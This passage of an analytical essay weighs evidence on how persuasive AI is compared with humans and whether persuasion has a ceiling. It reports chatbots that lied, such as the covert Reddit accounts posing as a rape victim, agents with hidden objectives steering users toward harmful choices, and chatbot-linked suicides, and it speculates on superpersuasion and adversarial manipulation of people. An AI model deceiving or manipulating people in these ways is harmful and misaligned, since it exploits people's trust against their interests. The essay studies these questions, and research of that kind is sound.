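Linch objects that the study overstates this result, since giving away a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary donations. The firm's history supports the objection. It had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, and they gave their own money, whereas participants in the experiment gave from a bonus they had received minutes earlier. A canvasser's skill may lie in persuading strangers to give enough to hurt a little, but no one in the experiment was asked to give that much.

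### Voters in three countries

Most of these targets had no particular reason to care about the policy. Voters choosing a president or a prime minister are harder to persuade, and Hause Lin and colleagues studied them in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and had them talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew they were talking to an AI.

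On a scale from 0 to 100, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters less, by 2.3 points according to CBS News and 1.5 according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health site. The same site reports shifts of about ten points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. David Rand, one of the researchers, called an effect that large in presidential politics shocking. He told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than that of campaign advertisements. Many participants still leaned towards the chatbot's candidate a month later.

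The comparison here is between chatbots and advertisements, so it provides little evidence about how chatbots rank against skilled humans. The pro-Harris effect was about four times that of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, but the conversations lasted six minutes, twelve times as long as a thirty-second advertisement. The advertisements therefore had a larger effect per minute of the voter's time, although nobody would expect twelve in a row to have twelve times the effect. The chatbot's advantage also depended on voters staying in the conversation, which the researchers had recruited them to do.

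### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Several campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 used AI chatbots to hold text-message conversations with voters, a setting close to the one in which AI had beaten the experts, except that these voters had not agreed beforehand to take part. Tadepalli concludes that this didn't work, on the evidence that one campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it texted, and that only 10–20% of those who replied stayed for an hour or more.

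CBS News attributes the first of these numbers to Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, whose campaign sent 23,000 texts and got into a conversation with about 400 people. The second comes from Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells the service, and describes people who reply to such chatbots in general. In July he had given different figures in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, saying that 5–10% of people respond and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts.

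The totals that the senders report suggest that the true share is nearer 1%:

| Sender | Texts or recipients | Conversations or replies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsi's campaign, West Virginia | 23,000 | about 400 | 1.7% |
| Vector Political, all its 2026 work | over 3 million | over 35,000 | about 1.2% |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | over 1.1 million | over 10,000 | about 0.9% |

The last row comes from Wisconsin Public Radio and is about a state Supreme Court race. Santalucia's higher figure may include people who reply only to ask for the texts to stop. Even if his 10–20% is right, only one or two in every thousand people texted have a long conversation.

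The average effect on everyone a campaign contacts is the share who engage multiplied by the average effect on those who do. If 1.2% engage and each of them moves by 4 points, the average person contacted moves by about 0.05 points. A chatbot twice as persuasive would raise that to about 0.1 points, as would an opening message that drew twice as many replies. But a reply rate of 1% has far more room to improve than the persuasiveness of a system that already beats champions. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that, across digital media as a whole, the number of people who see a message varies much more than how well it persuades them, so mass persuasion can depend more on exposure than on skill.

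### Whether winning attention is a separate ability

Tadepalli attributes the gap between experiments and the world to experiments removing the hard part of persuasion. Participants have signed up, are paid to read long messages and treat their partner as a trustworthy source, whereas a real canvasser first has to get people to listen. Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, takes the same view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calling persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the difficult one.

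The costs of campaigning fit this explanation. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. An AI conversation costs very little, so most of the money evidently goes toward getting people to listen. If conversation were the main expense, AI would save far more than a quarter to a half.

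If getting people's attention is a separate ability from arguing, a persuader could rank first at one and last at the other, and there would be no single ranking of persuaders. The experiments would also have compared AI with professionals on only half of the job, because the researchers' software supplied both with willing listeners. A canvasser's skill at stopping strangers in the street therefore did not affect the results.

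But the midterms don't show that AI is bad at getting voters to reply. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only if somebody replies. CBS News describes chatbots that send the opening message themselves, so practice evidently varies. Where a human sends the first text, a 1% reply rate measures how voters respond to political texts from people. Jessica Alter, who co-founded a group that helps Democratic campaigns with technology, thinks campaigns have made texting less effective by overusing it, and that AI is not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

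In a trial during the 2024 election, Matthew Diemer, a candidate for Congress in Ohio, used an AI system to make the first approach to voters. It called almost 1,000 of them in five minutes, and nearly all hung up within seconds of hearing that the caller was an AI volunteer, according to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*. Diemer thought that people didn't want to be on the phone at all, and especially not with an AI. A better voice wouldn't have helped with voters who hung up because the caller was an AI, though the technology has improved a good deal since then.

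Distrust of AI may hinder persuasion most when people are deciding whether to engage, a decision that participants in an experiment have already made. Lin and colleagues told their participants that they were talking to an AI, and the chatbots still persuaded them. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. But Diemer's voters left the conversation when they heard much the same disclosure.

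Researchers have started to study that decision directly. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and the UK to imagine hearing from a campaign they disagreed with. The contact was a human campaigner for some and an AI chatbot for others, and the wording was otherwise nearly identical. This makes the comparison fair, though someone imagining a campaign text has already given it more thought than most real ones get.

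A field experiment could properly separate the ability to get a reply from the ability to change minds in the conversation that follows. A campaign would randomly assign voters to receive an opening text written by an AI or by a skilled human, and count the replies. It would then randomly assign those who replied to an AI or a human for the rest of the conversation. If Parsi's campaign had split its 23,000 texts evenly between two kinds of opening, it could have reliably detected an increase in the reply rate from 1.7% to about 2.2%. Measuring changes of mind would be much harder because only a few hundred people would reply. Researchers would need to send millions of texts to do it.

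Getting attention also depends partly on position, not just ability. People listen to a senator because of the office and to a friend because of the friendship. AI already has some of this advantage. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that 10–15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. They start these conversations themselves and presumably trust the answers to some degree. A company that wanted its chatbot to favour a candidate would already have these voters' attention, so the difficulty of getting attention, which held up Parsi's campaign, would not protect them. This situation worried Altman in 2025, and it is why the politician in the earlier scenario believes an AI that has often been right.

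### Unused capability, slow adoption and effects too small to see

One reply from people who think AI is more persuasive than its record outside experiments suggests is that nobody has yet used the models to their full ability. The midterm chatbots are evidence for this. Convos, a firm that supplies them, restricts its chatbots to material that the campaign has approved. Vector has a second AI check each answer for errors before sending it, which slows the replies down. It also trains its chatbots in deep canvassing, which relies on long and sympathetic listening. These choices make sense for a campaign, but they give up much of the speed and the wealth of facts that put AI ahead of the debaters. The campaigns were in effect using something closer to the constrained AI, which only tied with humans.

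Adoption was also slow. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and wanted over 100 in 2026, but by July it had about half that many. Some clients wouldn't admit to using the technology because they didn't know how the public would react. A tool that few campaigns use can't have changed many votes, however well it works. But campaigns spend heavily on anything that seems to win elections, so a chatbot that visibly swung races would have sold with little marketing. Slow adoption is therefore evidence against spectacular effects, but not moderate ones.

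Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli considers this the most compelling evidence, but it is weakened by the correct reply that effects may be too small to see in election results.

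Polls miss by a few points for many reasons, and they would already have reflected any persuasion early in the campaign. These were also advertisements that campaigns had made with AI, which is different from an AI arguing with a voter. If all 35,000 of Vector's chatbot conversations moved people by 4 points, and this changed four votes in every hundred, they would have changed 1,400 votes across all the firm's races, in an election with roughly a hundred million voters. Nobody could detect that in the results, so the lack of a visible effect is evidence that the chatbots reached few people, but hardly any evidence of how well they argued.

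Foreign influence operations are a better case for Tadepalli, because the people who run them have few scruples and have tried for years. OpenAI described five operations in its first report on those that used ChatGPT, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This fits the attention explanation well, since these accounts had fluent text but no audience. But the report dates from 2024 and covers only operations that OpenAI caught. An operation that found an audience by passing as ordinary users might have been harder to catch.

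### The covert study on Reddit

The strongest evidence that AI can persuade people outside laboratories comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts there that posted arguments written by GPT-4o, but abandoned the study after a public backlash. Linch reports that the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them at the 98th percentile of real users. They did so partly by lying, with the AI posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

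Linch compares this with an OpenAI test in which paid raters placed arguments that GPT-4o had written in the style of the same forum at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Linch takes the gap as a sign that ordinary tests understate what a model can do. That may well be right, but the two tests also measured different things. OpenAI's raters judged how good an argument was, while the Reddit users said whether it had changed their own minds. The Reddit accounts could also invent a life story to suit the discussion.

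Linch also argues that the lying makes the study more realistic, because anyone who used AI persuasion to do serious harm would lie too. This argument is persuasive but limited. If deception counts, an AI from 2024 already outperformed nearly all the amateurs on a forum devoted to argument. But the 98th percentile is not superhuman, because one user in fifty did better, and most of the users the AI beat were presumably arguing for fun.

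The study also fits the attention explanation better than it first seems to. People who post on r/ChangeMyView ask for counter-arguments and read them closely, so the AI had their attention from the start, which a campaign text does not. Its invented identities led them to trust it. Under these conditions, the AI was roughly as persuasive as it is in laboratory experiments.

### Linch's estimate

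Linch estimates, with moderate uncertainty, that AI is still less persuasive than the median professional. This seems low, given that AI has beaten champion debaters and working fundraisers. Linch reaches the estimate by using a very broad definition of persuasion and by trusting the general impression of AI's effects in the world more than a limited number of experiments in contrived settings.

The second step is questionable because how much persuading AI has visibly done depends on who uses it, for what and how often, as well as on how good it is. If slow adoption and cautious chatbots explain most of the missing effects, the real-world record is a poor reason to rate the ability itself lower, and Linch's estimate is too low for an AI used skillfully and unscrupulously. The estimate is more defensible as a description of what people can get out of AI today.

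A single estimate of how AI ranks against human persuaders has to average over very different performances. In a typed conversation about policy with a willing target, AI is more persuasive than the best experts anyone has recruited. When it phoned voters in Ohio, it could hardly keep one on the line, which is worse than most volunteers would do. Its overall rank could therefore range from below the median human, if cold calls get more weight, to above the professionals, if long conversations do.

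## Whether persuasion has a ceiling

An activity can have a clear order of players and still have a low ceiling. In noughts and crosses, for example, even a perfect player can only draw with a careful opponent. Persuasion could have a high ceiling without a clear order. Three persuaders could each do best with a different audience, so that nobody could rank them, while all three fell far short of what is possible with each audience.

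A ceiling is the best result any persuader could get with a given target, topic and channel, so each combination has its own. Some ceiling must exist, because success rates can't exceed 100%, but people disagree about how far below 100% it lies and how close skilled humans already are to it. If people start at an average of 50 on a 0–100 scale of agreement, no persuader can raise that average by more than 50 points. The leading models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026 raised agreement by 13.9 points, which would be just over a quarter of the possible gain. From that starting average, the ceiling for a conversation of that kind would be somewhere between 13.9 and 50 points.

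### The argument from noise

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, argues on LessWrong that the ceiling on persuasion is probably modest. He points out that noughts and crosses rewards skill very little, medicine and law reward it more, and chess and mathematics reward it so much that a tiny group dominates everybody else. He thinks activities like chess are rare and usually have clear rules, objective measures of success and little noise. Persuaders instead work in noisy social settings, with people who react differently in different contexts and resist when they sense hostility.

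He offers evidence from politics and sales. Famous politicians rose to power once or twice, and he knows of no good example of one who succeeded repeatedly in different political environments. Training helps salespeople reach a fairly low level of skill, but after that their results depend mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

The political evidence is thin, because a politician who has won power in one country has no reason to start again in another. Noise lowers the ceiling when it settles the outcome regardless of what anyone says. If 30% of targets would agree with any persuader and 40% would refuse every persuader, the worst persuader gets 30% and the best possible one gets 60%. But if noise just makes results vary from one attempt to the next, a better persuader can still have far more successes over many attempts.

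Poker is noisy in this second way. Players depend on luck, can't see each other's cards and adapt to each other's habits, yet in 2017 a program called Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. So noise and adaptive opponents don't by themselves keep skill near the human level. But poker has fixed rules and Libratus could practise against itself, and a persuader has neither advantage. Gietelink Oldenziel's argument therefore gives a stronger reason to think that excellent persuaders are hard to produce than to think that there is a limit on how good one could be.

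A reader's comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people who find something blocking their goals analyse it and change how they think, so the people a persuader is trying to influence keep changing. The commenter compares this to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved no single method can answer for every program. The comparison goes too far, because it would apply equally to human persuaders, who often succeed anyway, and because a persuader needs to predict only some people some of the time. But people do adapt, and a trick that works today may fail next month, especially once newspapers have described it. The ceiling on persuasion may therefore be higher for a first encounter than for a year of them.

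### A prediction about self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most tasks are unlike chess. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their joint work, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limit on human ability. In chess, people are limited by computing power, and a machine can supply more of it. Writing has limits intrinsic to the task, and medical research is limited by missing knowledge. More computing power would not directly remove either limit.

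In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that in some areas humans are already close to the limit of performance, because events are partly random and much of the error is therefore "irreducible". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critical reply from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, quotes this passage. In a later guide on their site, Narayanan and Kapoor add that their views aren't specific to any particular kind of AI, so the prediction about persuasion should apply to more than the chatbots of 2025.

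A 2026 response on LessWrong claims that events are already proving both predictions wrong. On persuasion, it cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in one-on-one debates. It also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man whose chatbot may have encouraged him to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

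To refute the prediction, an experiment would have to compare AI with trained humans and measure an act that was bad for the target. The evidence so far rarely does both:

| Evidence | Trained human rivals? | Measured an act? | Against the target's interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in one-on-one debates | No | No | No |
| AI against debaters and canvassers, on policy | Yes | No | No |
| AI against canvassers, on donations | Yes | Yes | By a few pence |
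| AI against information cards, on investments | No | Yes | Unclear |
| AI with hidden objectives | No | A decision | Yes |
| Suicides after conversations with chatbots | No | Yes | Yes |

The donation experiment comes closest to testing this prediction. Claude persuaded people to give away more of their bonus than professional canvassers did, so if self-interest means money, the prediction has failed for very small sums. But people who give to Save the Children may be doing what they want. The same difficulty affects experiments on political behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) covers actions as well as opinions, but someone who acts for a cause they have come to support isn't obviously acting against their interests.

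Participants in the investment experiments by Akbulut and colleagues staked real bonus money, but the funds were fictional, so nobody can say that the risky one was a bad choice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes better evidence of harm, from an experiment by Sabour and colleagues. Conversational agents with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the agents weren't told which tactics to use. This shows that AI can do what Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, but not that it does it better than a skilled con artist.

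The suicides are the most serious acts on the list, and a chatbot's influence on some very vulnerable people may be enormous. But each case has many possible causes, and nobody knows how often trained humans would have had the same influence on the same people. These cases give some evidence of how much the ceiling varies from person to person, but very little of how AI ranks against humans.

"Against their own self-interest" also covers two situations. A person may give up money because a persuader has misled them about what they will get in return, and success then depends mainly on whether the person trusts the persuader. Or the person may understand the consequences and go ahead anyway, in which case the persuader has to change what the person wants.

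A better test would pay people for correct answers and have AI and professional salespeople try to talk them into wrong ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used part of this design. The researchers told the model that its only goal was to get participants to choose its answer, correct or not, and authorised it to lie. Adding professional salespeople and enough money that losing it would hurt would test the first situation directly.

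### Where the burden of proof lies

AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It argues that someone who had seen only their native village could not have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. The best person in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Forecasting has also passed each of its supposed limits. An observer in 1980 might have named professional pundits as the upper limit, one in 2010 the unusually accurate "superforecasters" whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and one in 2020 teams of superforecasters.

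Scott Alexander had made much the same argument in reply to nostalgebraist's doubt that an AI could create a "super-cult". Alexander wrote that Socrates might have thought nothing could be colder than about 40°F, because Athens rarely gets colder than that. The actual limit, absolute zero, is far colder, and scientists placed it there based on careful experiments and theory. Alexander argued that anyone who claims the best manipulator yet seen marks the limit of manipulation should have similar grounds.

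It would be a strange coincidence if the most persuasive person in history had reached the exact limit, but that person could have been just short of it or far below it. We couldn't tell which from a long succession of record-breakers. Suppose talent ran from 0 to 100 and people were spread evenly along it. The best of 100 people would score about 99 on average, and the best of a million about 99.9999. New champions would keep beating old ones, but none would ever pass 100. If talent followed a bell curve instead, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. There would be no limit, but each new record would require a much bigger population.

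Alexander's reply also doesn't address part of nostalgebraist's doubt, which was about a particular kind of target. Alexander's examples of Hitler and Muhammad show that leaders have built much larger movements than Hubbard's, but not that any leader could win over a person who dislikes all such movements. The ceiling on persuading that person could be low even if the ceiling on the size of a movement is very high.

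Absolute zero is an awkward analogy for someone who expects persuasion to have a lot of room to improve, since temperature does have a floor. Physicists could also estimate that floor without getting near it, because the pressure of a gas falls steadily as it cools, and extending the line gives zero pressure at about −273°C. Research on persuasion has no comparable regularity from which to estimate a limit.

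Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, tries to estimate the limit for forecasting. It uses a scale on which the average human scores 0, professional superforecasters 35, the best human team 40–50 and a perfect forecaster 100. Alexander then supposes that AI will improve on the best humans by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. Depending on which advance he uses, the best possible AI would score 56, 65 or 85. The highest estimate comes from chess, where the best programs can give the best humans a handicap of about 2.4 pawns.

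These scores mean less than they seem to. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to an event that was going to happen, the three hypothetical AIs would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. Alexander finds even the smallest gain exciting, but none of the AIs is close to foreseeing the future. The estimates are deliberately rough, and Alexander sees about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans rather than level off near them. In May 2026 the best general-purpose models were still far below professional forecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so this half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction had not yet failed.

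Alexander also explains why some events leave little room for skill. Sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so even an excellent forecaster can't do much better than a simple statistical model. Old political disputes may be similar. Both sides have spent decades looking for the best arguments, and most voters have already heard them. That might be why chatbots moved Americans by only a few points on Harris and Trump but moved people much further on British policies they had thought about less. There could be even more room for persuasive skill on a private decision that nobody has lobbied the target about.

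### A ceiling that can be calculated

Economists can calculate the ceiling exactly for one kind of target. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow calculated it in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) for a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict every defendant. The judge is perfectly rational, knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor can't lie but can choose what kind of investigation to run, as long as the judge knows how it works and hears the result.

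Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because the 30% chance of guilt is below the 50% needed to convict. An investigation that always reveals the truth produces convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions from a less accurate investigation, which incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result therefore means exactly a 50% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge has reasoned correctly, even knowing that half of those convicted are innocent.

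No prosecutor can win more than 60%, because a rational person's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the belief they started with. If you expected the evidence to make you more confident of guilt on average, you should already be more confident. Let p be the starting belief, t the belief at which the judge convicts, and q the share of cases in which the judge's belief reaches t. The average belief afterwards is at least q × t, and it has to equal p. So

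q ≤ p / t

which here gives 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If the judge needs to be 90% sure, the limit falls to 0.3/0.9, or 33%. Other targets have other limits:

| Starting belief | Belief needed to act | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% |
| 5% | 90% | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.1% |

Both numbers in the formula describe the target, so any prosecutor who can do the algebra reaches the limit, and a far more intelligent one gets the same result. The belief needed to act also tends to rise with how serious a mistake would be, so the same person may be easy to talk into signing a petition and almost impossible to talk into opening a prison gate. The last row could describe a guard who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a prisoner's release is justified, and who needs to be 99% sure before opening the gate.

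However, the limit applies to what the target expects across many cases. Whenever a defendant is guilty, the judge convicts. The judge's starting belief can also be wrong. If 80% of defendants are guilty but the judge believes 30% are, the same investigation produces convictions in 89% of cases. A rational target is therefore well protected against false claims, but much less so against true claims they thought unlikely. A persuader whose claim is true can do far better than the formula seems to allow.

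### How real people differ from the judge

Real people often misjudge evidence. They may forget, for example, that the persuader chose which evidence to show them. Suppose a judge thinks that an investigation would incriminate only one innocent person in ten, when it actually incriminates everyone. One incriminating result raises the judge's belief in guilt from 30% to 81%, so a judge who needs to be 50% sure convicts every time. A judge who needs to be 90% sure would not convict after one such result, but two that seemed independent would raise the belief to 98%, and the limit would disappear for this judge too.

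Persuaders can also lie, but this doesn't always help them. A rational judge who knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction and can invent results without penalty will ignore everything the prosecutor says, so the prosecutor will win no cases, fewer than an honest one would. If the judge believes every word, the prosecutor will win them all. When persuaders can lie, the ceiling depends mostly on how much the target trusts them, so an AI adviser that has been right a hundred times has a much higher ceiling than a stranger.

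A firm starting belief seems to protect people even from a persuader who may lie. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the model was told to build rapport and was allowed to lie, but its false claims were still at a disadvantage with people already confident of the truth. This is what the formula predicts, even though these participants were not ideal reasoners.

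The judge in the model also has stable preferences, which people often lack. One commenter who replied to Gietelink Oldenziel suggested that how easily a person can be persuaded depends on how far their preferences are from being fully coherent. Someone who prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Vienna and Vienna to Rome would pay a little for each change of holiday and end up back where they started. Wording can also change a preference without adding any information. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two responses to a disease that threatened 600 people. The safer programme was chosen by 72% of people who read the results as lives saved, but by only 22% of those who read the same results as deaths.

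A shift of 50 points from wording alone is far larger than the effects in experiments on political persuasion. But the participants had no settled view about an imaginary disease, and each saw only one description. When a target has conflicting wishes, a persuader can decide which one the target acts on. Such conflicts help the persuader much less when the target would hate the outcome however it was described.

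People can also be harder to persuade than the judge. They ignore good evidence, get bored, or stop listening, as the Ohio voters did when they hung up. The formula therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit for real people, but it does show that the target alone can set a ceiling, and that someone who reasons perfectly can still be persuaded of false things.

### From the salesman to total control

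Since nobody can calculate the ceiling for real people, it helps to ask which kinds of influence are possible at all. *Levels of superpersuasion* distinguishes several. Leaving out the subhuman level, which its author thinks AI has already reached, they are roughly:

| Level | What the persuader can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Persuade you as well as the best salesman at a local car dealership, or someone in your life who really wants something |
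| Charismatic | Win you over to a cause you would never have chosen, as history's most persuasive leaders did with some people |
| Hypnotic | Get much stronger effects than those leaders, by tailoring the message to each of a great many people or by getting someone to do things they would never normally do |
| Total control | Make you do anything your body is capable of |

The hypnotic level includes two different abilities. A persuader who speaks to millions of people individually can have an enormous total effect without raising the ceiling for any one of them, but getting one person to act completely out of character requires a higher ceiling for that person. According to the post, the first is plausible and the second would be surprising. Even the first might add less than it seems to, because advertisers and political movements already tailor their messages to different groups. Tailoring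 them to more than about a hundred types of person probably wouldn't make much difference, according to the post.

Evidence about actual hypnosis gives little support to the idea of hypnotic persuasion. *Levels of superpersuasion* says that hypnosis works only on suggestible people who are ready for it, that it can't make them harm themselves or others, and that they may just be playing along. The post compares this to selling someone a car, which is close to impossible unless they want one.

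That comparison understates how far persuasion can change opinions, since chatbots have moved people towards candidates they opposed, if only by a few points. It is more convincing about drastic acts. Many people have tried to develop hypnosis, and they would have had strong incentives to use a version that worked on the unwilling. But their failure to find one is evidence only about methods humans have been able to find. A system could study far more conversations than any hypnotist and might find other methods, though nobody has yet produced an example.

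To have total control, a persuader would have to produce whatever brain state leads to the desired action. In experiments on rats, researchers have triggered and suppressed seizures by making particular neurons sensitive to light and then shining a light on the exposed brain. This shows that outside input can produce a specific brain state, but only after the researchers had physically altered the brain. A seizure is also a general breakdown, which is probably much easier to cause than a coordinated act like crossing a room and picking up an axe.

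Artificial neural networks offer a better reason to take the possibility seriously. An attacker who knows a network's internal settings can often design an input that looks harmless to people but makes the network give any answer the attacker chooses. If brains have similar weaknesses, a strange sequence of words or sounds might have a strong and specific effect on a person.

But these attackers usually calculate the effect of each small change in the input or, like the programs that beat KataGo, practise on a frozen copy of the network. Nobody can do either with a human brain. Attacks that work on one network often work on another with similar training, so a persuader could try developing attacks on simulated people and then using them on real ones. Success would depend on how closely the simulations matched the target's brain, and a simulation that predicts a person's survey answers may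 work nothing like that person's brain. Attackers can also adjust every pixel of an image without anyone noticing, whereas a listener would notice if ordinary speech turned into nonsense.

### What a conversation can carry

A more practical obstacle is the limit on how much a persuader can communicate to the target. A short message can pick out a particular response, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 ten-word sequences, but it relies on what the listener already knows. For example, a single word can launch an attack if the listener has agreed in advance what it means. A persuader who needs to supply new facts and reasons must send much more, which is why the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when its messages were limited to 51 words.

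The persuader also has to learn enough about the target. *Levels of superpersuasion* compares people to two computers that show the same picture while one runs Windows and the other Linux. An attack that works on one will usually fail on the other, and someone who sees only the screens can't tell which is which. Similarly, two people might give identical answers in a conversation but respond very differently to the next message.

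Critics of this argument can reply that a persuader can also use information from outside the conversation. The commenter who raised incoherent preferences also points out that a lot of data about almost everyone is online. A persuader with years of someone's messages would know much more about them than a stranger could learn in fifteen minutes. So far the benefit seems small, since personal information added only 0.4 points in the *Levers* experiments, but that information was much less detailed than years of messages would be.

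The post also suggests that behaviour may be like the weather, too chaotic for anyone to control for long. This is a good objection to a plan that depends on one perfectly chosen message setting off a long chain of events. It is a weaker objection to a long conversation, because the persuader can respond to the target's reactions without having to predict them all in advance. Restricting a persuader to a single message, or cutting off the replies, therefore removes the chance to adjust as well as limiting how much the persuader can say.

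Even if the right message exists and would fit through the channel, the persuader still has to find it. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) models persuasion by information mathematically and proves that finding a persuasive message is "NP-hard", meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Recognising a good message once someone supplies it is much easier. That would explain how a person can know all the relevant facts and still change their mind when someone else puts the right ones together.

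The search is difficult because a persuader who can include or leave out each of 40 facts has more than a trillion possible selections, and each extra fact doubles the number. The persuader often can't choose each fact separately, because one fact may matter to the target only in light of another. However, the proof concerns the hardest cases, and a persuader needs only a good message, not the best one. Lawyers routinely find effective arguments without checking every combination. A system with much more computing power could search further and get closer to the ceiling with a given target, but it wouldn't raise the ceiling.

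## How an AI could out-persuade every human without a single scale

Different people respond to different persuaders, so a system could get closer to the ceiling with many targets by borrowing a different human's methods for each. If it could imitate all the good persuaders and choose the right one every time, it would do better overall than any of them. The LessWrong commenter who complained that sceptics refute only the extreme claim relies on this argument, saying that any one salesperson, politician or cult leader fails with most people, but most people are susceptible to someone.

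### What combining persuaders can achieve

In the invented example, persuader A has the highest average success rate across the three audiences, 30%. But A is the most successful of the three only with the first audience (60%), while B is with the second (50%) and C with the third (40%). A system that copied the best persuader for each audience would average 50%. This takes no new level of skill, because a human already achieves each of those rates. A, B and C can't be ranked on a single scale, but the system does at least as well as each of them with every audience, so it ranks above all three.

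The commenter describes the combined system as the "convex hull" of human persuasion ability. Strictly, a convex hull contains only mixtures of the three persuaders, and mixing them doesn't help. A system that copied one of them at random for each audience would average 27.8%, less than A alone. The entire gain comes from picking the right persuader for each audience. If the system did this 40% of the time, and otherwise picked one of the other two at random, it would tie with A. If it picked the right one 70% of the time, it would average 40%.

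The copies also have to be good, because an AI could have the best average and still lose to each specialist with that specialist's best audience. A system that always chose correctly but achieved only four-fifths of each human's success rate would average 40%, well ahead of A. But A would beat it by 60% to 48% with the first audience, and B and C would each beat it with their own best audience.

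Even a system that copied human persuaders perfectly would do no better with any audience than the best human does with that audience, so copying supports only the weak conclusion that AI could beat the best humans at a stated task. The commenter hopes for more, a persuader who succeeds with most people most of the time. Whether combining persuaders achieves this depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose each persuader wins over one person in ten. If the people who respond to one are no more or less likely to respond to another, ten persuaders could win over 65% of people between them, and fifty could win over more than 99%. But no number of imitated persuaders would win over people who refuse everybody. Someone who responds to a persuader on one topic may also not respond on the topic that matters. For example, Hubbard's followers were open to Scientology, but perhaps none of them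 would have opened a prison gate.

### Whether a system can tell what suits whom

Political campaigns already try a simple version of this, called microtargeting, using data about voters to choose a message for each. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured what it adds, as MIT News reports in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about an immigration bill or universal basic income, then used the results to choose advertisements for over 5,000 others. Choosing by a single attribute, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Using up to four attributes was no more effective than using one.

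A 70% gain is close to the 67% gain in the invented example (from 30% to 50%), but advertisements start from a much smaller effect. If the best single advertisement moved opinions by 5 points, a 70% gain would raise that to 8.5. The benefit also varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign. Extra attributes may have added no gain because people differ little in other ways that matter, or because the data were thin. Four attributes with two values each divide people into 16 groups, and spreading 23,000 participants over 16 groups, two policies and many advertisements leaves few people for each combination.

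Tappin and colleagues tested messages on thousands of people to learn which message suited whom. Working this out from theory would be much cheaper, but Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, examined many theories and found none that reliably distinguished strong messages from weak ones. One message could be many times more effective than another with the same aim, and tailoring the language to subgroups had mixed results.

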